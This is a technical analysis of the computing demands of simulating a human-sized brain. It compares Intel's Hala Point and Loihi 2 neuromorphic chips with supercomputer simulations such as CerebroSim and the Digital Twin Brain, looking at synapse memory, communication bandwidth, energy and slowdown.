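Dividing 128 billion synapses by 1.15 billion neurons gives Hala Point about 111 synapses per neuron. A human brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the low end of published estimates, has more than 1,100. The number of machines needed therefore depends on which of the two has to match:

86 billion ÷ 1.15 billion ≈ 75 machines

100 trillion ÷ 128 billion ≈ 780 machines

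At 2,600 watts each, enough machines to match the brain's neuron count would use about 0.2 megawatts, and enough to match its synapse count would use about 2 megawatts. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point "Supercomputer"* estimated 226 kilowatts for 100 billion neurons, but it counted only neurons. Two megawatts is about 100,000 times the brain's power use, but thousands of times less than the 7 gigawatts projected for simulating a human cortex in real time with the technology of IBM's old "cat-scale" simulation.

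Even 780 machines is probably too few, because the advertised figure of 128 billion synapses per machine assumes that each synapse takes very little memory. Wang and colleagues report 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory per core, so Hala Point's 140,544 cores have about 18 gigabytes, or little more than one bit per synapse. The machine can reach 128 billion synapses only if each weight takes about one bit or if many connections share stored weights. At one byte per synapse, it would hold about 18 billion synapses, and fewer if addresses and delays also had to be stored.

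Addresses matter because brain wiring is sparse. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, a weight's position in memory shows which two neurons it connects. If most connections are missing, each remaining weight needs an address. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* that a matrix with about a third of its weights at zero took roughly 7.5 times as much memory in sparse form as in dense form.

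Neuromorphic chips can hold far fewer neurons in practice than advertised. In the fly experiment, each chip held about 11,500 neurons, just over 1% of the advertised million, and about 4 million of the fly's synapses.

| What has to match | Hala Points needed | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons at advertised capacity | 75 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 100 trillion synapses at advertised capacity | 780 | 2 megawatts |
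| 330 trillion synapses, the estimate for the cortex alone | 2,600 | 6.7 megawatts |
| 100 trillion synapses at one byte each | 5,400 | 14 megawatts |
| 100 trillion synapses at the density of the fly experiment | 21,000 | 54 megawatts |

The last row is pessimistic, since better software or a small change to the chip could fit more neurons on each core. On average the fly's cores used only 56% of their memory, because a limit on the size of their routing programs kept Wang and colleagues from adding more neurons. Even the pessimistic figure of 54 megawatts is well within what a large data centre uses, so power alone would not rule out such a machine.

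Hala Point's claimed speed is only useful if all the synapses are already in memory, so it wouldn't reduce the number of machines needed to simulate a brain in real time. If it runs 20 times faster than a brain, one machine could in principle simulate 20 pieces of brain in turn and keep up with real time, but it would have to replace its synapses each time it moved to the next piece. Sending 18 gigabytes over the links between chips would take at least 3.7 milliseconds, even if those links carried nothing else. Doing this 20 times for every simulated millisecond would take at least 74 milliseconds, which is 74 times slower than real time.

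Running faster than biology does improve the energy comparison. If 780 machines drew 2 megawatts while running 20 times faster than biology, they would use about 100 kilojoules per simulated second. A brain uses 20 joules per second, so the machines' energy use would fall from 100,000 times the brain's to about 5,000 times, provided they could sustain that speed with all their synapses in use.

### Why the links between chips fill up first

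Intel gives Hala Point three bandwidths:

- 16 petabytes per second between cores and their memory
- 3.5 petabytes per second between cores
- 5 terabytes per second between chips

Data can move between a core and its memory 3,200 times faster than between chips. Keeping synapses beside the neurons they feed takes advantage of this speed, but a spike still has to travel to wherever those synapses are.

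Suppose a packet takes 4 bytes. It needs 11 bits to tell 1,152 chips apart and 7 bits for the core, which leaves 14 bits for the axon index. The links between chips can then carry 1.25 trillion packets per second. In the worst case, the wiring is random and nearly every synapse is on a different chip from the neuron that drives it, so each synaptic event needs its own packet:

1.25 trillion ÷ 128 billion ≈ 9.8 events per synapse per second

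The cores can process 380 trillion synaptic events per second, or about 3,000 per synapse. With random wiring, the links would fill up before the cores reached half a percent of their capacity.

In real time, 9.8 events per neuron per second may be enough, since even high estimates of the cortex's average firing rate are only about 4 spikes per neuron per second. At 20 times real time, though, the links would allow only about 0.5 spikes per neuron per simulated second. The limit would be even lower if Intel's 5 terabytes per second is the total for all the links, because a packet that crosses ten links uses capacity on each one. Bursts of spikes would also fill some links while others were idle.

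Most connections in a brain are short, so a designer can ease the problem by putting neurons that communicate often on the same chip. One packet can also serve several synapses on the receiving core. Wang and colleagues tried this and needed 20 chips for the fly, because each core still had to store a separate entry for every connection. They also had to limit neurons to 4,096 inputs, although the most connected neuron had 10,356.

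Their other method saved memory by storing a weight only once when many inputs to a neuron shared it. This reduced the largest number of stored inputs per neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the whole connectome fitted on 12 chips. But each spike then needed a separate packet for every target neuron. The method also requires fixed weights, because if synapses learn, weights that started out equal will diverge and each will need its own space in memory.

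The fly network also slowed down as it became more active. With 1-millisecond time steps, one simulated second took 0.012 seconds in the sugar experiment, where most neurons were silent. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire at a steady background rate, a simulated second took 0.18 seconds at one spike per second and 4.8 seconds at 40 spikes per second. The chips ran faster than real time at 5 spikes per second but slower at 10. Brian 2 slowed down much less over the same range, so Loihi 2's speed advantage shrank from about 350-fold to about threefold.

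A system the scale of a human brain would need another layer of links to connect its machines. If a tenth of its 100 trillion synapses linked neurons on different machines, and each synapse carried one 6-byte packet per second, each of 780 machines would have to send about 77 gigabytes per second. Two fast data-centre network ports could carry that on average. At 20 times real time, each machine would have to send about 1.5 terabytes per second, and every core would have to finish each simulated millisecond within 50 microseconds. Communication is therefore a much bigger obstacle to an accelerated brain than to one running in real time.

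### Variation and faults

Analogue circuits vary because tiny differences in manufacturing change how easily current flows. Two neurons with the same settings may have different thresholds and respond differently to temperature. Engineers can measure each circuit and correct for its errors, or train the network on the chip itself so that it adapts to them. Both take longer as the machine grows. A network trained on one analogue chip may also need retraining on another.

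Variation over time can be useful. In July 2026, a team led by Yuchao Yang at Peking University and Zhitang Song at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a chip that stores values in phase-change memory, whose conductance drifts after a value is written. Engineers usually treat this drift as a defect. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) explains that the drift is predictable over a certain period, so the team used it to do part of the calculation.

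The chip reconstructed the folded surface of the cortex up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, an older GPU. This task involves recovering a shape from imperfect data, not simulating neurons. Outlook Business' *Chinese Brain Chip Claims to Outperform Nvidia A100 In Brain Mapping Test* reports that the researchers limit the comparison to this specialised task. The result is good evidence that designers can use device physics for a well-chosen problem, but it provides little evidence about large spiking networks.

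Digital chips avoid most of this variation, but they still fail. A system of 780 Hala Points would have about 900,000 chips. If each lasted 100 years on average, about 25 would fail every day. A large spiking network might tolerate losing some neurons, as brains do, but a core that stops responding could prevent all the others from moving on to the next time step. Its synapses would also be lost unless the system kept a copy elsewhere, and software would have to recalculate the destination addresses for every neuron that sent spikes there. An operator would need spare chips, regular backups and a way to reroute spikes while the network was running.

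### Software and training

Programming these machines is still slow and specialised. Wang and colleagues first rebuilt the fly model in a second simulator, which divided it into pieces and imitated the chip's limited precision. They then packed the pieces into cores, and found that Intel's software prepared the cores one at a time when it could have prepared many at once. Each chip had only 992 counters for recording about 11,500 neurons, and using them slowed the network so much that the team switched them off for speed tests.

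Intel released an open-source framework called Lava with Loihi 2 in 2021, partly because different groups' software and benchmarks were hard to compare. Three years later, Sandia still had to develop algorithms for Hala Point because nobody had owned a machine that large. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, researcher Brad Aimone says that small hardware had long forced his field to think about small algorithms. He expects the main advantages to appear at brain-like scales. His prediction is a reasonable argument for building Hala Point, but the published experiments have not yet tested it.

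Even with good software, someone has to choose the weights. Ordinary neural networks learn by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This works badly with spikes, because a small change usually has no effect at all and then suddenly produces or removes a whole spike. Researchers have three main ways round the problem:

- Surrogate gradients replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve during training, while the network itself still uses spikes. This works well, but training needs a lot of memory because the computer has to keep a record of every time step.
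- Conversion starts with an ordinary trained network and replaces its units with spiking neurons. Sandia's Whetstone tool does this for image-recognition networks.
- Local learning rules change a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. They suit chips with local memory and resemble plasticity in the brain, but nobody has used them to train anything close to a modern language model.

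The first two methods usually run on GPUs, so a neuromorphic machine saves energy only when it runs the finished network. Conversion can also reduce the savings, because representing a precise number with spikes takes many time steps. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimated the energy saved in one part of several spiking versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The saving fell from 85% in the smallest version to 65% in the largest, which needed longer time windows. The paper based these estimates on operation counts rather than measurements from a neuromorphic chip.

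### What the energy claims compare

Intel says Loihi systems can use 100 times less energy than conventional processors at up to 50 times the speed. Its supporting papers concern small tasks, such as processing audio and video as they arrive. These tasks suit the hardware well because their input changes little from one moment to the next, so a chip that responds only to changes performs little computation.

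Hala Point's most quoted figure, 15 trillion operations per second per watt, was measured on a network fed with noise. Only a tenth of the network's connections remained and a tenth of its neurons were active at any time, so the chips could skip about 99 of every 100 operations in the full network. Intel seems to include the skipped operations in its total. Hala Point processes 380 trillion synapses per second, which at one multiplication and one addition each is 0.76 quadrillion operations per second, but Intel advertises 20 quadrillion.

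On a dense workload, where it cannot skip any operations, Hala Point would perform 0.76 quadrillion operations per second at 2,600 watts, or about 0.3 trillion per second per watt. Nvidia's specifications for the H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, work out at about 2.8 trillion for dense 8-bit arithmetic. Neither figure was measured on a real task, but together they suggest that Hala Point's efficiency depends on sparse activity and that an ordinary GPU would be more efficient on dense workloads.

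Language models provide a better test because the measurements include real neuromorphic chips and real GPUs. Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters for the Loihi 2 chip. Most of the model's weights are −1, 0 or 1 times a scaling factor, so the chip can mostly add instead of multiply. They put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate chip. For comparison, they ran the same model on an H100 GPU and ran two conventional models of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and other devices.

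| Task | Loihi 2 | Jetson, conventional models | H100, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: tokens per second | 41.5 | 13 to 15 | About 13 |
| Writing: millijoules per token | 405 | 719 to 1,200 | About 10,000 |
| Reading 500 tokens: millijoules per token | 3.7 | 12 to 18 | 6.1 |
| Reading 16,000 tokens: tokens per second | 6,632 | 1,440 to 3,617 | 84,600 |
| Reading 16,000 tokens: millijoules per token | 3.7 | 5.3 to 11.5 | 0.9 |

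Loihi 2 did best at generating text, when the model has to produce each token (a word or part of a word) before it can start the next. It used about half as much energy as the Jetson and a twenty-fifth as much as the H100.

However, the H100 comparison is misleading for a busy data centre because it measured a single stream of text, which leaves most of a large GPU idle. When the H100 processed many tokens of a long input text together, its energy use fell from about 10,000 millijoules per token to 0.9. It was then nearly 13 times faster than Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy. A company serving many users can get some of the same benefit by generating their answers in parallel.

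The Jetson comparison is fairer, because a robot or phone often handles one request at a time. But the models were different. The Loihi 2 model averaged 39.6% on a set of language tests, compared with 51.1% for the better conventional model, which had 500 million parameters. The Loihi 2 model also used lower precision, and the comparison left out the layers that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Including them would take about seven more chips. Loihi 2's advantage in generating text is probably real, but it would be smaller if the Jetson ran an equally capable and equally compressed model.

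The experiment also shows that using more than one chip increases energy use and reduces speed. From measurements on a single chip, Abreu and colleagues had estimated 59 millijoules per written token, but the 24-chip system used almost seven times as much. The speed fell by about 40%. This network was easy to divide, since each chip only had to pass one set of numbers to the next, and the slowdown levelled off after about five chips. A brain has connections in all directions, so it would probably be harder to divide among chips. Abreu and colleagues expect further work to bring the energy use down towards the original estimate.

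The difference between the single-chip estimate and the later measurement on 24 chips may partly explain why other papers quote better results. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues that found up to ten times less energy use and four times the speed compared with small GPUs. Those ratios are closer to the single-chip estimate.

Spikes don't save energy by themselves. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) ran a spiking language model on an ordinary GPU and measured roughly 2,850 millijoules per token, about three times as much as a conventional model of similar size. IBM's NorthPole chip is not strictly a spiking chip, but it keeps memory close to its processors. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on image recognition. Much of the energy benefit of neuromorphic hardware may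 therefore come from moving data less, and designers of conventional AI chips can do this without spikes.

### The case for continuing

Kudithipudi and colleagues argue for larger systems in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature*. They say the field is at a critical juncture and needs scalable architectures, along with the software and community to support them. They also stress uses where size, weight and power are limited, which is where the strongest results so far have come. Speck, a chip that combines a vision sensor with a spiking processor, uses between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts on typical tasks, far less than any data-centre GPU could.

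Language models could also suit the chips better than the first tests suggest, because Abreu and colleagues used a model whose activity was mostly dense. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) trained a version of the same size whose activity contained many more zeros. It calculates that this would cut Loihi 2's energy per token by a factor of 3.5 for reading and 5.4 for writing, but did not measure either on the chip. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) built a working system on a reconfigurable chip, where skipping inactive parts of a model cut the estimated energy for writing by a smaller amount, 27.6%.

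The fly experiment is the best argument for using neuromorphic chips to model brains. The chips ran the fly network far faster than a conventional simulator did, helped by the network being irregular and mostly silent. But Wang and colleagues did not report energy use or compare the chips with a GPU. They suggest simulating brains on a mixed system, with neuromorphic chips for quiet regions such as the cortex and conventional processors for very active ones.

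A commercial machine on this scale still seems distant. Intel calls Hala Point a research prototype. Peddie (2026), in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new kind of chip, possibly neuromorphic, with the brain's 20-watt power use as the benchmark.

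## Simulating a human-sized network on supercomputers

A supercomputer has no special circuits for neurons, so researchers have to write the whole brain model as software. But they get more memory than neuromorphic machines offer and can use any neuron model. Since 2020, three teams have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human cerebellum or a whole human brain, though none of these networks could learn. Two teams reported their simulation speeds, which were between 65 and 578 times slower than real time.

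### One time step

Most simulators divide time into short steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds, and repeat the same work in each one. They spread the neurons over many computers, called nodes, that exchange messages over a fast network. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work into four phases:

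1. Update: each processor calculates the new voltage of its own neurons and notes which ones have fired.
2. Collocate: it gathers the identification numbers of those neurons into a buffer.
3. Communicate: the nodes send each other their buffers.
4. Deliver: each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and passes the effect on to its own neurons.

For the simplest point neuron, the update takes one line of arithmetic:

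V(t + Δt) = V_rest + (V(t) − V_rest) × e^(−Δt/τ) + I(t)

V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage, and I(t) is the input that arrives in this step. The time constant τ determines how quickly the effect of earlier input fades. With a τ of 10 milliseconds and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a neuron loses 1% of its voltage above V_rest in each step. If V passes the threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets its voltage.

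Delivery works much as it does on Loihi 2. The processor adds each synapse's weight to the target neuron's slot for the time step when the delay ends. With 0.1-millisecond steps, a 1.5-millisecond delay puts the weight in the slot 15 steps ahead. When the simulation reaches that step, the update phase reads the slot's total as I(t) and clears the slot for reuse.

The shortest delay in the network determines how often the nodes have to communicate. No spike can affect another neuron before that delay has passed, so the nodes can work independently until then. In the network that Schöfmann and colleagues used, the shortest delay is one time step, so the nodes have to exchange spikes after every step.

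### Where the time goes

Suppose a network has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and each neuron fires once per second. In every 0.1-millisecond step, the machine has to update 86 billion neurons but deliver only about 10 billion synaptic events. A processor can update its neurons in the order they are stored in memory. But the neurons that receive synaptic events are scattered across memory, and each delivery requires little more than one addition, so the processor spends much of its time during delivery waiting for data.

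Arithmetic speed therefore matters most in the update phase, and memory speed matters most in delivery. The network between the nodes limits communication.

Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, simulated the cerebellum on the machine that was Japan's flagship supercomputer until 2019. They increased the model's size in proportion to the number of nodes, so that each node always had the same amount of work. The table breaks down the computing time, in seconds, for each simulated second.

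| Nodes | Neurons | Synapses | Communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 150 | 223 | 83 | 456 |
| 40,000 | 148 | 229 | 48 | 425 |
| 82,944 | 150 | 225 | 202 | 578 |

Simulating the neurons and synapses took about as long on 82,944 nodes as on 40,000, but communication took four times as long. Yamaura and colleagues suspect that the system had placed neighbouring pieces of the model on distant nodes. Nodes may also have spent longer waiting for the slowest one, because small differences in workload matter more as the number of nodes grows.

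### The memory wall

The memory wall is the growing gap between how fast processors do arithmetic and how fast data reach them. By a common estimate, the peak speed of server processors has grown 3-fold every two years over the past two decades, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for bandwidth between chips. At those rates, processor speed grows about 240-fold in ten years, memory bandwidth about 10-fold, and bandwidth between chips about 5-fold.

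LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, shows how far calculation speed has outgrown data transfer speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists a peak speed of 120.6 trillion calculations per second for each node. A node can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory and exchange 200 gigabytes per second with other nodes. It could therefore do about 120 calculations in the time it takes to read one 8-byte number from that memory, and about 4,800 in the time it takes to receive one from another node.

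Memory capacity has also fallen behind processing speed. LineShine has about 240 times the peak speed of the K computer but only about 10 times the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

### A cerebellum and a whole brain

The three human-scale networks all use point neurons.

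| | K computer (2020) | Digital Twin Brain | CerebroSim (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the brain | Cerebellum | Whole brain | Whole brain |
| Neurons | 68 billion | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 5.4 trillion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Hardware | 82,944 nodes | 14,012 GPUs | 18,432 nodes |
| Source of the wiring | Rules based on anatomy | Brain scans and rules | Brain scans and rules |
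| Slowdown | 578 | 65 to 119 | Not given |
| Evidence of realism | Animal firing rates and an eye reflex | Scans of one person | Firing patterns in two conditions |

The cerebellum's regular structure suits it to simulation on a supercomputer. Yamaura and colleagues assigned each node one square millimetre of the cerebellum and connected neurons with probabilities based on anatomical studies. Most connections were short, so each node needed to exchange spikes only with its neighbours. About 99% of the model's neurons were granule cells, the tiny cells that make up most of a real cerebellum. The model had only about 79 synapses per neuron, so it was much less demanding to simulate than expected from its neuron count.

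Most of the model's cell types fired at plausible rates. The large Purkinje cells averaged 55 spikes per second, compared with 49 to 67 in rodents, but the Golgi cells averaged only 0.1, compared with 2 to 25. The model also produced realistic firing during a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. An animal's cerebellum learns from errors to improve this reflex, but the model had fixed synapses and received no error signal, so the test did not cover learning.

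Yamaura and colleagues point out that one minute of activity would take almost 10 hours to simulate. They expected Fugaku, K's successor, to run the model in real time because it would be 100 times as capable. Even a perfect hundredfold speed-up would leave the simulation nearly 6 times slower than real time, so the software would have to improve as well.

The Digital Twin Brain, developed mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, covers the whole brain. Lu, Du and colleagues based it on scans of the project's senior scientist (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). The team used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the grey matter in each of about 24,000 small cubes of brain, called voxels, and distributed the neurons accordingly. A second type of MRI scan traced the bundles of axons between voxels. The team filled in the rest from other scans and general knowledge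 of anatomy.

These scans are far too coarse to show individual connections. An average voxel contains 3.6 million neurons, and only 0.72% of voxel pairs had a measurable connection. This leaves about 4 million measured values to constrain 47.8 trillion synapses, or one value for every 12 million synapses. The scans also can't show which way signals travel along a bundle.

Lu and colleagues give each cerebellar neuron an average of 100 inputs and every other neuron 1,000, which adds up to 23.9 trillion synapses, exactly half the published total. They may have counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor. Another paper on the project, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), puts the real brain's total at one thousand trillion. By that figure, which is probably too high, the model has less than 5% of the brain's synapses.

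The simulation slows down as the network becomes more active. One simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes, and 118.8 seconds at 30. Extending the line through the first two points gives about 53 seconds for a silent network, so at low activity most of the time goes to work that has to happen whether or not neurons fire. Neurons in a real cortex probably average fewer than 4 spikes per second, but lowering the model's activity to that level would not make it much faster.

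The time steps were also 1 millisecond long, ten times longer than in the K model. Lu and colleagues found that, over one second, neurons' voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with much finer steps. They considered this acceptable for comparisons with brain scans. A study that depended on the exact timing of spikes would need shorter steps and correspondingly more computing.

### What a brain scan can validate

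Lu and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses until its activity matched functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. The resulting correlation with the resting brain was 0.93. Because the model had been tuned to the same signals, the correlation measures how well it fit them, not how well it could predict new data.

The researchers tuned a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then used the results to set up the full-sized network of 86 billion neurons. The larger network produced very similar scan signals, so functional MRI could not distinguish it from one more than 400 times smaller. A good match in these signals is therefore no evidence that the extra neurons do anything useful.

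A second experiment was a better test. One of the researchers looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each was. The team fitted the model's activity in one visual region to his scans and let the signals spread through the rest of the model, which it had not fitted to the task. The average correlation across the brain was 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and about 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated at 0.575 with his real ones. This suggests the large-scale wiring carries some information about how activity spreads, though the evidence comes from one person and 30 trials.

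### A mouse cortex in more detail

Point-neuron models leave out the shape of a cell, although signals interact in its dendrites before they reach the cell body. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation on Fugaku that included cell shape and covered the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that each branching neuron consists of many compartments, and that the program tracks ion flows and voltage in each.

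The published simulation shows the cortex at rest. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse cortex, so the model's wiring can't be a copy of one animal's. The simulation does show how much computing power biological detail requires. Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 nodes, which works out to about 62 neurons per node. At that density, simulating a human brain would take 1.4 billion Fugaku nodes. CerebroSim, which uses point neurons, puts about 4.7 million neurons on each node.

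### CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses

CerebroSim, released in September 2026 by a team at Sun Yat-sen University, has more than twice as many synapses as the Digital Twin Brain. Its neurons and large-scale wiring also come from MRI scans. It has about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere. The program draws each synapse's weight and delay from a bell-shaped distribution. The synapses stay fixed because the team thinks biologists don't yet know enough to set learning rules for a whole brain.

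The main difficulty was communication. The full simulation ran as 294,912 processes, 16 on each node, and the average process had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others in messages averaging only 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so each message used roughly 4% of what an 8-kilobyte packet could carry. If every process sent its messages separately, a single round would produce about 5.6 billion of them.

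Standard communication software can avoid this by sending all the spikes to every process, which then discards those it doesn't need. This results in fewer, larger messages, but the processes spend a lot of time sorting through irrelevant spikes.

CerebroSim instead relays messages through intermediate processes. It arranges the processes in a virtual grid, and each one sends packets only to others in the same row. A process combines all messages with the same next stop into one packet. The receiving process keeps the messages it needs and regroups the rest for the next stage. Feng and colleagues found that a three-dimensional grid usually worked best. If the grid were a cube, each process would exchange packets with about 200 others, and any message could arrive within three hops.

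Biological delays leave time for this detour. The average spike message isn't due for about 76 time steps, although some are due in the next step and others after 354. CerebroSim sends the urgent messages first and uses any spare capacity to send others early. The receiver holds an early spike until the correct step, so the results don't change. Most communication can then take place while the processors are calculating. In tests, the whole program ran 59% to 262% faster with this method than with the standard one.

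If two threads within a process add input to the same neuron at once, one of the additions can get lost. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which make threads wait for each other. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to one thread, and only that thread may change it. This avoids the waiting, but every thread has to look through the incoming spikes. The program also fetches the next synapses from memory before it needs them.

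### Regenerating synapses from random seeds

CerebroSim can also run without storing synapses. A computer's random numbers come from a formula with a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. When a neuron fires, the program builds a seed from information such as the neuron's number and the group of connections involved. It uses the resulting sequence to work out the targets, weights and delays of the neuron's synapses, delivers the spike, and discards these values. The next time the neuron fires, the program produces the same synapses.

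Regenerating synapses saves memory at the expense of more arithmetic, which is sensible on a machine with so much unused processing power. Feng and colleagues measured the saving on 144 nodes holding 0.78% of the model's brain regions. A more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%. They did not report the same comparison for the whole brain or make clear how far the full run relied on regeneration.

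Regeneration works only when the wiring is random, because the seed reproduces one arbitrary network out of all those that fit the statistics. A real brain's wiring contains details that this method would not produce, so a program would have to store them. Each synapse would need 23 bits, or about 3 bytes, to identify one of the 4.7 million neurons on a node, plus space for a weight and usually a delay.

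The synapses also have to stay fixed. If a synapse became stronger through learning, regenerating it from the seed would erase the change. A partial solution would be to regenerate the targets and delays and store only the weights. At 2 bytes each, 100 trillion weights would take 0.2 petabytes. This would allow a randomly wired network to learn, as long as it didn't grow new connections.

### What CerebroSim's speed figures leave out

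Feng and colleagues report a sustained speed of 24.44 petaflops, or quadrillion calculations per second. The 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of about 2,220 petaflops, so the program used 1.1% of their peak speed. Delivering spikes involves little arithmetic for each piece of data, so the low percentage isn't necessarily a sign of bad programming. It does make peak speed a poor guide to how large a brain model a machine can run.

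CerebroSim holds the record for the number of synapses, but Feng and colleagues don't report its slowdown. The main calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't say how much brain activity it covered, so readers can't work out whether it is fast. If it covered one second, the slowdown would be about 2,900, far worse than the Digital Twin Brain's, while a minute would make it about 50, which is slightly better.

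The paper's scaling results are clearer. When the model grew in proportion to the machine, from 144 to 18,432 nodes, the main calculation kept 91% of its efficiency, or 77% with start-up and shutdown included. Running the whole-brain simulation on 18,432 nodes instead of 4,608 made it about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal factor of four.

A model of half the brain scaled less well. Its efficiency fell to 71% on 18,432 nodes because each node had too little calculation to cover the time spent on communication. A whole brain on twice as many nodes would have the same work per node and would probably hit the same limit. Adding nodes can make the simulation somewhat faster, but with diminishing returns.

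The evidence that CerebroSim behaves like a brain is thin. Feng and colleagues compared the firing of 5,638 neurons from four voxels under "normal" and "epilepsy" conditions, and described the epileptic firing as more irregular and clustered. The comparison shows that the model can produce two different patterns, but not that either matches a recording from a person. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and functional MRI signals, and expect better models of blood flow to reduce it.

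### Storing 100 trillion synapses

A simulation can store its synapses instead of regenerating them. Schöfmann and colleagues use 7 bytes per synapse: 4 for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the target. Eight bytes is a reasonable minimum for a large network with fixed synapses, because less precise weights would leave room for longer target numbers. A synapse that learns also needs a record of its recent activity, which could easily bring the total to 16 bytes.

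Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. The 18,432 nodes that CerebroSim used together have 1.18 petabytes of fast memory and 9.4 petabytes of slower memory.

| | 8 bytes per synapse | 16 bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion synapses | 0.8 petabytes | 1.6 petabytes |
| Per node | 43 gigabytes | 87 gigabytes |
| Share of the fast memory | 68% | 136% |
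| Share of the slow memory | 8.5% | 17% |

At 8 bytes per synapse, all the synapses fit in fast memory but leave only 21 gigabytes per node for everything else. At 16 bytes, at least a quarter of them would have to go into slow memory. With 330 trillion synapses, the estimate for the human cortex alone, the network would need 2.6 petabytes at 8 bytes per synapse or 5.3 petabytes at 16. Either amount would still fit in the machine's total memory.

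Real programs need more than this minimum. The K simulation used 0.80 petabytes for 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 148 bytes per synapse, including the memory for neurons and everything else. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would take nearly 15 petabytes, more than LineShine has. A human-sized network could therefore fit on today's largest machines only if the program used memory more efficiently.

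Plasticity would add to memory traffic as well as storage. The processor only reads the weights of fixed synapses, but it also has to write new values for plastic ones. Many learning rules compare when the two connected neurons fire, so each time a neuron fires, the program has to find its incoming synapses as well as its outgoing ones. Finding the incoming synapses is slow if the list is sorted by sending neuron, so the program would need a second index, which takes more memory.

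This traffic seems manageable by a rough calculation. If each of the 100 trillion synapses carried one spike per second, and each spike required reading 16 bytes and writing 16 bytes, the machine would move 3.2 petabytes per simulated second. Its fast memory could in theory move about 147 petabytes per second. The scattered addresses are a bigger problem. Each of the machine's 11.2 million processor cores would handle about 9 million synaptic events per simulated second. If a core had to wait 100 nanoseconds for each event, a typical delay for main memory, it would spend 0.9 seconds waiting per simulated second.

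Such memory delays alone would not explain a slowdown by a factor of 65 or more. However, the calculation assumes that the work is spread evenly and leaves out neuron updates, communication and the second lookup that many learning rules need.

Slowdown also matters much more once a network can learn. A few simulated seconds are enough to study a rhythm or a reflex, but learning takes far longer. A three-hour training session would take 72 days at a slowdown of 578, and one year of experience would take 65 years at a slowdown of 65.

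### GPU clusters and on-chip memory

Other groups have concentrated on storing every synapse and running smaller networks faster. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, tested a GPU version of NEST, a standard simulator in neuroscience. Their largest network had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Each neuron had 11,250 inputs, far more than in any of the human-scale models. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Digital Twin Brain does not store information about individual synapses. Its memory capacity is consistent with this, since its GPUs had only 224 terabytes, less than 5 bytes for each of its 47.8 trillion synapses.

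With as many synapses per GPU as Golosio and colleagues tested, a network of 100 trillion synapses would need about 40,000 GPUs. They expect JUPITER, a European supercomputer whose newer GPUs can hold more, to handle 100 trillion synapses and 20 billion neurons, roughly the size of a human cortex. To estimate the needs of larger machines, they had four GPUs build their share of a bigger network without simulating its activity. Memory and set-up time can be estimated reasonably well this way, but not how fast the finished network would run.

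Even fairly small networks can be slow to simulate. Golosio and colleagues also simulated parts of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. Their new method cut the time to build the network from 686 seconds to 56, but the simulation still ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs.

Nodes can save time by waiting for each other less often. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, describe a simulator whose nodes run several steps ahead without checking that every spike has arrived. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neurons to an earlier state, recalculates them, and cancels any spikes they should not have sent. On a model of a marmoset's brain, this method made an existing simulator up to 1.4 times faster on as many as 174 nodes. The gain is useful but small compared with a 65-fold slowdown.

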